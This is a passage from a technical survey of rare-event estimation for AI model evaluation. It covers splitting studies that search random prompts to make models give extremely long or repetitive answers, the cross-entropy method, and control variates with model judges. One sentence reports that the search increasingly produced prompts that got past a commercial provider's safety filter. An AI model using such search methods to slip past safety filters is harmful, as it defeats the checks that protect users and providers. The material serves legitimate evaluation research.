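e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, Q is a random projection into the embedding space, and R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ. The token whose embedding is nearest to e_ℓ goes into that position. Q and the rotations stay fixed during a run, so the normal distribution of z defines an exact reference distribution over prompts. Small changes to z usually change only some of the tokens, which lets the chain explore similar prompts.

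The study measures very long answers and extreme repetition. Both waste computing power, and both have the graded scores that splitting needs. The score for length is the number of tokens, and an answer counts as very long if it has at least 20,000. The score for repetition uses the fractions of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. It is one minus the product of these three fractions, and the threshold is 0.99.

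Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2026. The open-weight models always chose the most likely token, so only the prompt was random. The two commercial models used their providers' default sampling, and their estimates therefore include randomness in the answer as well. Some results for very long answers were:

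| Target model | Surrogate | Estimated probability | Runs of the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort tested | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

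RareTrap first draws 200 prompts. If at least 20 cause the behavior, it reports the direct estimate and stops without splitting, as it did in 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models. The study's advertised estimates from as few as 200 runs come from these cases. The other 24 evaluations used 1,000 particles and one to three further rounds of 900 runs each, for a total of 1,900 to 3,700.

At these probabilities, splitting can't save much. Even if all the particles were independent, the gain would be about 2.5 for the GPT-5.4 estimate and 28 for the Claude estimate in the table. The real gains are smaller because each later round starts from only 100 survivors, and each survivor produces a chain of nine further states.

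The paper compares RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, with five RareTrap runs in each. The average for each configuration fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, as did most individual runs. The paper limits its claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities covered by this comparison.

Other results in the study suggest that single runs can be quite inaccurate. An answer of at least 32,768 tokens can't be more probable than one of at least 20,000, yet for Qwen3-14B with the same surrogate, the estimates were 0.0076 at 32,768 tokens and 0.0039 at 20,000. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate rose from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000. If the runs used the same random matrices, the errors are much larger than the roughly 14% that the formula for independent particles gives for Qwen3-14B. If the matrices differed, the reference distributions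 did too, so the estimates aren't directly comparable.

Ties are another source of error. RareTrap multiplies its estimate by 0.1 for every completed level, even if more than 10% of the particles are at or above it. In one test with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two levels for Qwen3-14B were both 275 tokens. Every particle that passed the first level also passed the second, so the correct factor for the second was 1. Using 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too low. The study reports no probability for that run. The step-by-step algorithm above avoids this bias because it counts the particles that pass, but it can still get stuck at the same level.

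The runs also produce examples of how the failures happen. For OLMo-3-7B, the levels rose from 479 tokens to 992 and then jumped to the 20,000-token threshold, which suggests that answers past about a thousand tokens often don't stop on their own. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses consisted entirely of hidden reasoning, with no visible answer. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter, but only about 30% by the fourth level, because splitting favored prompts that got through.

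The choice of surrogate can change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude, as it nearly did for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Increasing the prompt length from 20 token positions to 80 also lowered the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.010 to 0.00086. The 40 tokens of a prompt need not form a sentence, so these prompts have little in common with what people ask a chatbot. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are controlled measures for comparing models under the same prompt distribution, not estimates of how often the behaviors occur in deployment.

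## The cross-entropy method

Like splitting, the cross-entropy method uses levels, but it uses them to build a proposal for importance sampling. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher at the Technion in Israel, published the first version in 1997 and designed it to find the proposal that gives the estimate the lowest variance. In 1999 he replaced the variance with cross-entropy, which is much easier to minimize and gave the method its name. The standard account is *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* by De Boer, Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein (2005).

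The evaluator first picks a family of distributions that includes the reference distribution, such as normal distributions with any mean. The algorithm then searches the family for a good proposal:

1. Start with the reference distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw N samples from the current proposal and score them. Set the level so that a fixed share of them, usually 1% to 10%, lies at or above it. If this would go past the threshold for failure, use the threshold.
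3. Keep the samples at or above the level, and give each its importance weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), where g is the current proposal.
4. Refit the proposal by choosing the member g_v of the family that maximizes Σ w(xᵢ) ln g_v(xᵢ) over the kept samples.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the level has reached the threshold.
6. Draw new samples from the final proposal and estimate p by ordinary importance sampling.

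Step 4 is *weighted maximum likelihood*, the usual method of fitting a distribution to data, but with some data points counting more than others. For many families of distributions, the fit can be calculated directly, without a search. The new mean of a normal proposal is the weighted average of the kept samples. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) shows that, for a variable with a fixed list of values, the new probability of each value is its weighted share of the kept samples. The weights correct for drawing the samples from the current proposal instead of the reference distribution, so the fit describes failures as they would occur under the reference distribution.

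In the five-standard-deviation example, with very large samples and the top 10% kept in each round, the levels are 1.28, 3.04, 4.60 and 5, and the mean of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and 5.19. Splitting needed six intermediate levels for the same event because it kept sampling from the reference distribution above each level, while here each refit moves the mean of the proposal past the level. Four training rounds of 1,000 samples, plus the roughly 570 that the final estimate needs for a relative error of 10%, come to about 4,600 samples. Plain Monte Carlo would need around 76,000 times as many for the same accuracy. The evaluator also didn't have to know in advance where to put the proposal.

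De Boer and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network of five links with random lengths, where the rare event is that the shortest route across is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final run of 100,000 gave an estimated probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Direct sampling needed 100 million samples for the same error, about 950 times as many. The fitted proposal also showed which links mattered, since it made the first link nearly seven times as long on average and the second almost five times, but lengthened the third by less than a third.

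### A divergence in place of the variance

The perfect proposal g* is the reference distribution conditioned on failure. The cross-entropy method looks for the member of the family closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = average of ln(g*(x)/g_v(x)) over samples from g*.

Only g_v depends on the parameters, so minimizing D means maximizing the average of ln g_v(x) over failures. Step 4 estimates this average with importance weights. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018) that importance sampling requires roughly e^D samples.

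A small divergence usually goes with a small variance, but different values of v minimize them. The variance depends on the average weight of the failures, and therefore on g*/g_v, while D depends only on the logarithm of that ratio. A few failures with very large weights can therefore greatly increase the variance while barely changing D. The difference hardly matters in the normal example, where the divergence is lowest at a mean of 5.19 and the variance is lowest near 5.1, because both means need about 570 samples. De Boer and colleagues prefer the divergence because minimizing the variance generally requires a complicated numerical search.

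The refit also depends on how good the samples are. Kroese and colleagues considered 80 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, for which the probability of at least 48 heads is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The best proposal in their family gives every toss a 60% chance of heads, but five rounds of 10,000 samples gave chances that varied widely from toss to toss. A typical estimate from such a proposal was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a reported relative error of 30%, so the error bar was much too narrow. When they fitted the proposal to 10,000 draws from a Markov chain that samples g* directly, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸. They report that the ordinary method becomes less reliable as the number of tosses grows.

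*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was an early large application of the method. The researchers simulated a self-driving car among five others on a stretch of California highway and estimated how often it came dangerously close to a collision. The score was the shortest time to collision during the drive. Each simulation had about 500 random inputs, 404 of them weights in the neural network that drove the other cars. To keep the importance weights numerically stable, the researchers held the covariance of those 404 network weights fixed and let each mean move by at most 0.01. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed the tested car in, and the traffic behind it drove faster. The proposal reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. For the rarest event, 100,000 weighted simulations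 gave an estimate of (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵, and 1.3 million direct simulations gave (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵. But training took another 500,000 simulations. If the training served only one estimate, that estimate would take 600,000 simulations instead of 100,000, so the method would beat direct simulation only where it reduced the variance by more than a factor of six, and the largest net gain would be a factor of about 2.7.

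### Failures on school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics problems. They wrote nine templates, each with roughly 100,000 versions. In one template, somebody juggles some number of balls, of which a certain fraction are golf balls, and a certain fraction of the golf balls are blue. The reference distribution makes every version equally likely. The target models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem K times, with K between 4 and 24, and the problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

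The failures were highly concentrated. In the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures had 2/7 as the fraction of blue balls, one of 31 possible fractions. The model would calculate 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen's failures had 1 as the water's part of the ratio. Qwen tended to convert the cups of water into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. Increasing the number of votes generally made the failures even more concentrated.

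This concentration suits the cross-entropy method. The proposal gives each parameter its own independent distribution, initially uniform. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm draws between 500 and 100,000 problems, keeps the failures, and computes the weighted share of failures at each parameter value. It then moves the proposal a tenth of the way toward those shares. This *smoothing* keeps a value's probability from dropping to zero, which would exclude it from all later rounds, just because one round found no failures there. De Boer and colleagues recommend moving 40% to 90% of the way for optimization, so a tenth is unusually cautious. After ten rounds, about 35% of each parameter's distribution is still the uniform one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A defensive mixture then draws a fraction λ of the samples from the reference distribution, with λ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

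Checking all this with fresh answers would have taken too many queries, so Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to every version and simulated each vote by drawing K of them at random, with replacement. They estimated the reference probability from a billion simulated votes. This estimate is very precise, but it describes the stored answers rather than the model itself. If all 16 stored answers to a version are correct, that version can never fail in the simulation, though the real model might occasionally get it wrong.

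The gain compares the number of problems needed for a 99% confidence interval of a given width. For the cross-entropy method, the researchers count only the larger of the training draws and the final sample, reasoning that the training draws can be reused in the estimate. Counting both would at most halve a gain. They also report the best combination of sample sizes among those whose intervals contained the reference value in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. An evaluator with a new model couldn't make that selection, so the published gains are somewhat optimistic.

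| Model and problem | Votes | Failure rate | Gain, for λ from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, popping corn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0–1.2 |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5–5.4 |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7–4.5 |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 14–16 |
| Gemini, harvesting fruit | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1–1.3 |
| Gemini, harvesting fruit | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8–3.5 |
| Gemini, harvesting fruit | 16 | 0.095% | 83–156 |

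Apart from the last row, the gains in the study range from 0.95 to about 17. They tended to be larger when failures were rarer and when more votes had filtered out the scattered ones.

The estimates are precise enough to distinguish between models that would score equally well on an ordinary benchmark. On the fish problem with 16 votes, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

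Each template has only about 100,000 versions, however, so an evaluator could run them all instead of using an estimator. Some of the final samples contained a million draws, about ten times the number of versions. The small space makes the method easy to check, and the savings would matter for problems with far more versions.

### Why concentrated failures can bring no gain

The gains were mostly modest, although one might expect a large gain from sampling a value more often when it accounts for 82% of the failures. A simple example shows why. Suppose 5% of inputs have parameter value A, and those inputs account for 80% of failures. The proposal changes only how often A appears. If A has probability q under the proposal, a failure with value A has weight 0.05/q and any other failure has weight 0.95/(1 − q).

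The average squared weight of the samples, counting non-failures as zero, is then

p × [0.8 × 0.05/q + 0.2 × 0.95/(1 − q)] = p × [0.04/q + 0.19/(1 − q)].

For direct sampling, q = 0.05 and the bracket equals 1. When p is small, the gain is 1 divided by the bracket.

Fitting the proposal to the failures, as in step 4, sets q to 0.8. The bracket becomes 0.05 + 0.95, which is 1 again, so the gain is exactly 1. Failures with value A now appear 16 times as often, but the other failures appear about a fifth as often as before and each has a weight of 4.75, so they add as much variance as the first group removes.

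| How the proposal treats A | Share of samples with A | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 5% | 1 |
| Lowest variance | 31% | 2.5 |
| Half fitted, half reference distribution | 42.5% | 2.4 |
| Fitted to the failures | 80% | 1 |
| Pushed further | 95% | 0.26 |

The square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated agents gives the lowest variance, with about 31% of the samples going to A. The defensive mixture with λ = 0.5 gives A a similar share, so it recovers nearly all of the possible gain. Slow smoothing helps in the same way, and a faster, more exact fit would have done worse. With the settings that Kim and colleagues used and λ = 0.1, about 49% of the samples would have value A after ten rounds, for a gain of 2.2.

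The result doesn't depend on the numbers 5% and 80%. Suppose a parameter has any number of values, value j has a share Pⱼ of the inputs and a share Fⱼ of the failures, and the proposal matches the failure shares. Each value that has any failures then adds Fⱼ × Pⱼ/Fⱼ = Pⱼ to the sum in the bracket, so the gain is 1 divided by the share of inputs with those values. If every value has some failures, the gain is 1, however unevenly the failures are distributed. If the other 95% of inputs in the example never failed, the gain would be 20.

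The juggling problem resembles the example. The fraction 2/7 appears in about 3% of versions and 82% of failures, so the best possible split on that parameter alone has a gain of about 3, and an exact fit has a gain of 1. The reported gains on this problem ranged from 2.4 to 5.4, depending on the number of votes. Failures were also spread unevenly across the values of the other parameters, which probably explains the higher gains.

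The gain of 156 comes from a problem that asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year. Gemini tends to get 35 × 43 wrong, and with 16 votes, almost no other pair of numbers still causes failures. The template allows 9 field sizes and 60 yields, so 1 in 540 versions contains this pair. Gemini must fail on about half of them to produce the overall failure rate of 0.095%. A proposal that drew only this pair would have a gain of about 1,100. With λ = 0.1, smoothing keeps so much of the uniform distribution that only about 41% of samples contain the pair, which lowers the gain to about 280. The time the algorithm takes to find the pair may explain much of the remaining difference from 156.

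Errors in the fit can also compound when there are several parameters. If each parameter has an independent distribution, a failure's weight is a product of one factor per parameter, so a failure with unusual values for two parameters gets two large factors. Without smoothing or a defensive mixture, a few such failures could make the method much worse than direct sampling. Independent distributions also can't represent failures that depend on parameters having matching values, and Wu and Hilton's token-by-token tilting has the same weakness.

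### Finding the first failures

Rubinstein's algorithm raises the level gradually because a refit is useless when almost none of the samples are failures. The version that Kim and colleagues use has no intermediate levels and scores each sample only by whether the vote is right or wrong. A round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged, so the method must first find failures by direct sampling. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 draws per round, there is a 37% chance that all ten rounds contain no failures.

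The need to find some failures by direct sampling first limits the gain. Suppose the algorithm needs about ten such failures before it learns anything useful, which takes around 10/p draws. Direct sampling reaches a relative error of 10% with 100/p draws, so at that accuracy the gain can't be more than about 10. At a relative error of 1%, direct sampling needs 10,000/p draws, and the limit rises to about 1,000. Most of the estimates in the study had relative errors near 1% or below, so large gains were possible. An evaluator who only needs the order of magnitude of p would gain little or nothing.

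Reusing stored answers also limits how rare the failures can be. The study excludes nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because their stored answers produced no failures. The "five nines" in the title would allow a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵, but the lowest rate the researchers could estimate was 17 times that, at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for gpt-oss-20b on the fish problem. For combinations without failures, they give an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, calculated as if from a million independent draws. Those draws reuse answers to only about 100,000 versions, so the limit is probably too low for fresh answers.

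The number of wrong answers among the K votes could have served as a graded score, since it measures how close a problem came to failing. With intermediate thresholds on this number, the proposal could first be fitted to problems that the model gets wrong in only three of 16 votes. This could still steer the proposal away from real failures if problems with a few wrong answers differ from those with a wrong majority.

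### Choosing among a few settings

Angell and colleagues use the same objective to choose their steering strength, mixing fraction and switching point, without refitting anything round by round. They list a grid of possible settings and generate responses to a tenth of the requests, picking the settings at random for each response. Every candidate setting φ then gets the value

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ) ln g_φ(xᵢ),

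where k is the number of responses, I(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w(xᵢ) is the response's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the random mix of settings. The setting with the lowest value makes the observed failures most likely, after weighting, and becomes the proposal for every request. Trying a setting takes no new responses or verdicts from the judge, just one pass of the model over each stored response. A grid of hundreds of settings therefore costs far less than generating test responses for each.

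For a single request, this is the divergence from g* apart from constants that don't affect the choice. A request's weighted failures add up, on average, to its failure probability, so if the objective simply averages over requests, one that fails 10% of the time counts about a thousand times as much as one that fails once in 10,000. The settings would then depend mostly on requests that direct sampling could handle anyway. Dividing each request's term by its estimated failure probability would even this out, but it would also give more influence to the requests with the fewest observed failures.

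The objective also has the problem from the 5% and 80% example. It ranks a proposal that draws A 80% of the time above one that draws A 31% of the time, even though the first needs 2.5 times as many samples. The usual reason for accepting this no longer applies when there is only a grid to search. The same pass over the stored responses can estimate the average squared weight under any setting, as the average of I(x) w(x) f(x)/g_φ(x), where f(x) is the response's probability under the target model. An evaluator could minimize this estimate directly, but it is noisy because it multiplies two importance weights, so a single unusual failure can dominate it. The logarithm in L(φ) keeps a setting from being ranked low merely because it makes one failure very unlikely.

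## Control variates and cheap correlated measurements

Importance sampling and splitting change which inputs or responses the evaluator examines. Control variates keep the sampling unchanged and correct the estimate using a second, easier measurement of the same samples. Suppose a human expert decides whether each response is a failure, and a keyword filter roughly predicts the verdict. If the filter flags 12 of 1,000 sampled responses, but its long-run average is 10 per 1,000, the sample probably contains slightly too many failures, so the evaluator can lower the estimate.

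Write Y for the verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and C for the cheap measurement, the *control variate*, whose true average is γ. If Ȳ and C̄ are the averages over n samples from the reference distribution, the estimate is

p̂ = Ȳ − β(C̄ − γ).

The term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, however poor the cheap measurement is. Its variance is

[Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, C) + β² Var(C)]/n.

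This is lowest at β = Cov(Y, C)/Var(C), and substituting that value leaves

Var(p̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between Y and C. The gain is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²), which is only 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and rises to about 50 for a correlation of 0.99.

### Recall times precision

Suppose the cheap measurement is a yes-or-no detector. Its *recall* τ is the share of failures that it flags, and its *precision* π is the share of its flags that are failures. The detector flags a fraction γ = pτ/π of all samples. Y and C are both 1 with probability pτ, so their covariance is pτ − pγ, and

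ρ² = p(τ − γ)² / [(1 − p) γ (1 − γ)].

When p and γ are both small, this is approximately pτ²/γ, which equals τπ. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) proves that, in the limit of rare events, the control variate multiplies the variance by 1 − recall × precision, provided that the precision doesn't shrink to zero. The best β is then close to the precision, because if one flag in ten is a real failure, ten more flags than expected suggest one more failure than expected.

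A detector with recall and precision both at 0.9 gives a gain of about 5.3. If its precision drops to 0.1, the gain falls to 1.1. A gain of 100 requires the product of recall and precision to be 0.99, which means about 0.995 for each if they are equal. For an event with probability 10⁻⁶, a detector with that precision can raise only about five false alarms per billion samples.

High recall is fairly easy to get, but precision falls with the failure rate unless false alarms become rarer too. The table follows one detector, which flags 90% of failures and 1% of everything else:

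| Failure probability | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 48% | 1.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 8% | 1.08 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9% | 1.008 |

This is why control variates are better suited to estimating average scores than tail probabilities. Even if a detector kept its gain of 5.3 however rare the failure, the number of runs needed would be proportional to 1/p. Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% would take 19 million runs.

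Engineers often use a simplified simulator as the correlated measurement. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes estimators that combine several such models, each with its own coefficient, and divide the computing budget according to how much compute each model needs and how the models are correlated. A smaller language model could serve the same purpose if it answered the same prompts as the target model. But if it fails on every prompt the target model fails on, and on nine times as many others, its recall is perfect, its precision is 0.1, and the gain is again only 1.1.

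A control variate can be weakly correlated with a rare event even when the underlying quantities are strongly correlated on ordinary cases. Iyanda and Arief consider a quantity and a stand-in for it, both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.98. The event is the quantity exceeding a high threshold, and the control variate records whether the stand-in exceeds a high threshold. The squared correlation between the event and the control variate, ρ², is only 0.54 when the event has a probability of 10⁻³, and 0.38 at 10⁻⁶. It tends to zero as the event gets rarer, because the two variables rarely reach their extremes together.

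The information available to the detector also limits the gain. Iyanda and Arief show that ρ² can't exceed Var(h(x))/(p(1 − p)), where h(x) is the chance of failure given everything the detector observes. Model A in the first section failed only on particular prompts, so a perfect detector of those prompts would remove all the variance. Model B failed equally often on every prompt, so h(x) is constant for any detector that reads only the prompt, and such a detector can't help.

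### Estimating the detector's own average

The formula for p̂ needs γ, which evaluators usually have to estimate by running the detector on M further samples without asking for the expensive verdict. If they pool these with the n fully evaluated samples, the variance becomes

Var(p̂) = (Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ² M/(n + M)].

With ρ² = 0.81, the gain is 1.7 when M = n, 3.8 when M = 10n, and about 5 when M = 100n.

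Those extra samples take work too. Suppose every sample goes through a first step, which produces the response and runs the detector, and some also get a verdict, which takes more work. Iyanda and Arief derive the best way to split a fixed amount of work between the two. For ρ² = 0.81, this split gives a gain of 3.7 if a verdict takes 100 times as much work as the first step, and 2.1 if it takes ten times as much. For the detector with recall 0.9 and precision 0.1, extra samples don't help unless a verdict takes more than about ten times as much work as the first step. A human verdict may well take that much. If the judge is a small program and most of the work is running the target model, extra samples save little.

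### Model judges as control variates for human labels

Evaluators of language models mostly know the method as *prediction-powered inference*, the name that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave to a general framework for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate of an average as

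p̂ = λ × (average of C over unlabeled samples) + (average of Y − λC over labeled samples),

which is a control variate with λ in place of β. The original version sets λ to 1, so it takes the detector's average and adds a correction for its average error. For rare failures that choice can do harm. Relative to direct sampling, the variance is (1 − τ) + τ(1 − π)/π, even with unlimited unlabeled samples. That is 0.2 when recall and precision are both 0.9, but 8.2 when precision is 0.1. Later versions fit λ to the labeled data.

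Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, tested the method on win rates, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's. They used two public collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and MT Bench, and took the average of all the human labels for a pair of models as the true win rate. With GPT-4 as the control variate, they needed about 12% fewer human labels, a gain of 1.14. The best result came from an eight-billion-parameter reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer) trained further on comparisons between other models. With it, they needed 24.8% fewer labels on Chatbot Arena (a gain of 1.33) and 12.6% fewer on MT Bench. In 1,000 repeated evaluations per setting, the error fell by almost exactly the amount expected from the correlation.

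Zhou and colleagues also replaced the human labels with GPT-4's verdicts and used small reward models as the control variate, which saved between 13.5% and 22.8% of the GPT-4 verdicts. Win rates are often near one half, where false alarms reduce the savings only slightly, so these small gains reflect the judges' weak agreement with the people or with GPT-4.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can save more than half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For rare failures, the recall-times-precision rule gives the same limit. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the target model has failures, it must raise at least as many false alarms as the number of failures it catches, so its precision is at most one half and the gain is at most 2. The savings in Dorner and colleagues'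 experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

### A test at one in a million

No published study appears to have tested control variates on language-model or image-classifier failures with probabilities below 10⁻⁴. Eshra and colleagues don't mention the method in their survey of earlier rare-event work on language models. Iyanda and Arief tested it at probabilities down to 10⁻⁶, but on a simulated local power line that overloads on rare days. They set the overload threshold by numerical integration, so they knew the true probability exactly.

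The best practical detector tested was an ensemble of decision trees that used the day's temperature, the demand forecast and whether there was a storm. The gain fell only from 2.8 at a probability of 10⁻³ to 2.5 at 10⁻⁶, close to the limit set by the available information. At 10⁻⁶, a 95% confidence interval of ±10% would take 150 million simulated days instead of 380 million. Training the detector took only about 12,000 more.

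The result depended on training the detector mainly on hot days with high forecasts. After training on 10,000 ordinary days, the same kind of detector had a ρ² of 0.05 at an overload probability of 10⁻⁴ and was useless for rarer events. The evaluation also had to contain enough overloads to fit β. With only about two, the correction could increase the variance, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. About twenty were enough, but at a probability of 10⁻⁶, collecting that many takes about 20 million simulated days. If a sample contains no failures, the fitted β is zero and so is the estimate.

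### Choosing which cases to label

A detector helps much more when the evaluator uses it to choose which cases go through resource-intensive labeling. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator first runs the detector on many cases and groups them into strata by its output. The evaluator then labels a random sample from each stratum and weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of all cases.

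If each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, the variance for a rare event falls by the factor 1 − τπ, just as with a control variate. The benefit comes from giving some strata more than their share. For a fixed number of labels, the best allocation is proportional to a stratum's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For an event with probability 10⁻⁴, the gains in labels are:

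| Recall | Precision | Gain as a control variate | Gain with the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 59 |

Precision now matters little. The gain is limited to a factor of 1/(1 − recall), because the evaluator can find the missed failures only by searching the unflagged cases. With recall 0.9 and precision 0.1, the best allocation gives the unflagged cases 92% of the labels. An evaluator who labeled only flagged cases would underestimate the failure rate by 10%.

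This reduces the number of labels needed but may not reduce the number of target model runs. In the same example, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 118,000 labels instead of a million, but finding enough flagged cases requires running the detector on around ten million cases. The target model has to generate all ten million responses if the detector scores responses, but only the selected ones if it scores prompts alone. In the prompt-only case, the method amounts to importance sampling over inputs, and the best allocation follows the same square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated agents.

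Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these uses of a judge's scores on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. For the question-answering systems, people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The researchers labeled a quarter of each set and compared the estimates with the average of all its human labels. On the preference sets, sampling without strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling in proportion from ten score bins. With the bins, the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins had already used most of the information in the scores.

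Unequal allocation had much larger effects, ranging from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase for the question-answering systems. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in the top bin as almost certainly correct, so the rule gave that bin five labels instead of 25. But people accepted only 77% of those answers. A detector that is overconfident about the cases it doesn't flag would worsen an estimate of rare failures in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

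Pinterest uses a detector in this way every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that selects items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score, then corrects for the selection with importance weights. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. A language model supplies most of the labels, so its errors can still bias the estimate.

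The researchers tested this in a simulated population where 0.5% of items were violations. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score to select items made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, equivalent to having roughly 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, and wider than with no score at all, because violations with low scores then had very large weights. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a version that updates the selection probabilities as labels arrive, for datasets in which at most one item in a million is positive.

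### Combining control variates with importance sampling

Importance sampling can also make a control variate useful again, because failures are no longer rare among the samples. The detector from the first table gives almost no gain at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. But if a proposal raises the failure rate to 50%, gives all failures similar weights, and leaves the detector's recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, the detector gives a further gain of about 5 beyond the proposal's own. The evaluator needs the detector's average under the proposal, which can be estimated by running only the detector on samples from the proposal. In practice the false-alarm rate would probably rise, since a good proposal also produces many near-failures.

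*Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (2021) develops a combination of this kind for rare events, correcting a weighted estimate from a computationally intensive model with one from a faster model. It also calculates how much estimating the coefficient increases the variance. With one control variate and a coefficient fitted to K batches of samples, the variance is 1 + 1/(K − 3) times as large as with the best coefficient, if the batch averages are normally distributed. A control variate with ρ² = 0.09 therefore needs at least 14 batches to reduce the variance. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) found that importance sampling was always more efficient with control variates than without them in simulated overtaking maneuvers by automated vehicles.

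A low-fidelity model, which takes little compute, can instead help to build the proposal. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses the gradients of such a model to move samples toward likely failures, then corrects the estimate with importance weights. In one application, the low-fidelity model is a neural network that approximates a heat-flow simulation. As with the surrogate in Iterative Unalignment, its false alarms only waste some runs of the high-fidelity model.

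## Long sequences and many dimensions

The importance weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the terms are roughly independent, the standard deviation of that sum grows with the square root of the length. Suppose each term has a standard deviation of 0.32. After 20 tokens, a response one standard deviation above the mean on the log scale has about four times the weight of a typical one. After 200 tokens it has 90 times the weight, and after 2,000 tokens more than a million times. Eventually a few responses have nearly all the weight, and a sample of many thousands gives no more information than those few. Statisticians call this *weight degeneracy*.

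### How many samples a divergence requires

The rule that importance sampling needs about e^D samples comes from a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis. As before, g is the proposal, g* is the reference distribution conditioned on failure, and D is the average of ln(g*/g) over failures drawn from g*. The theorem has two halves:

- With n = e^(D+t) samples, the average of |p̂/p − 1| is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(ln(g*/g) > D + t/2).
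- With n = e^(D−t) samples, the chance that p̂ reaches even (1 − δ)p is at most e^(−t/2) + Pr(ln(g*/g) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

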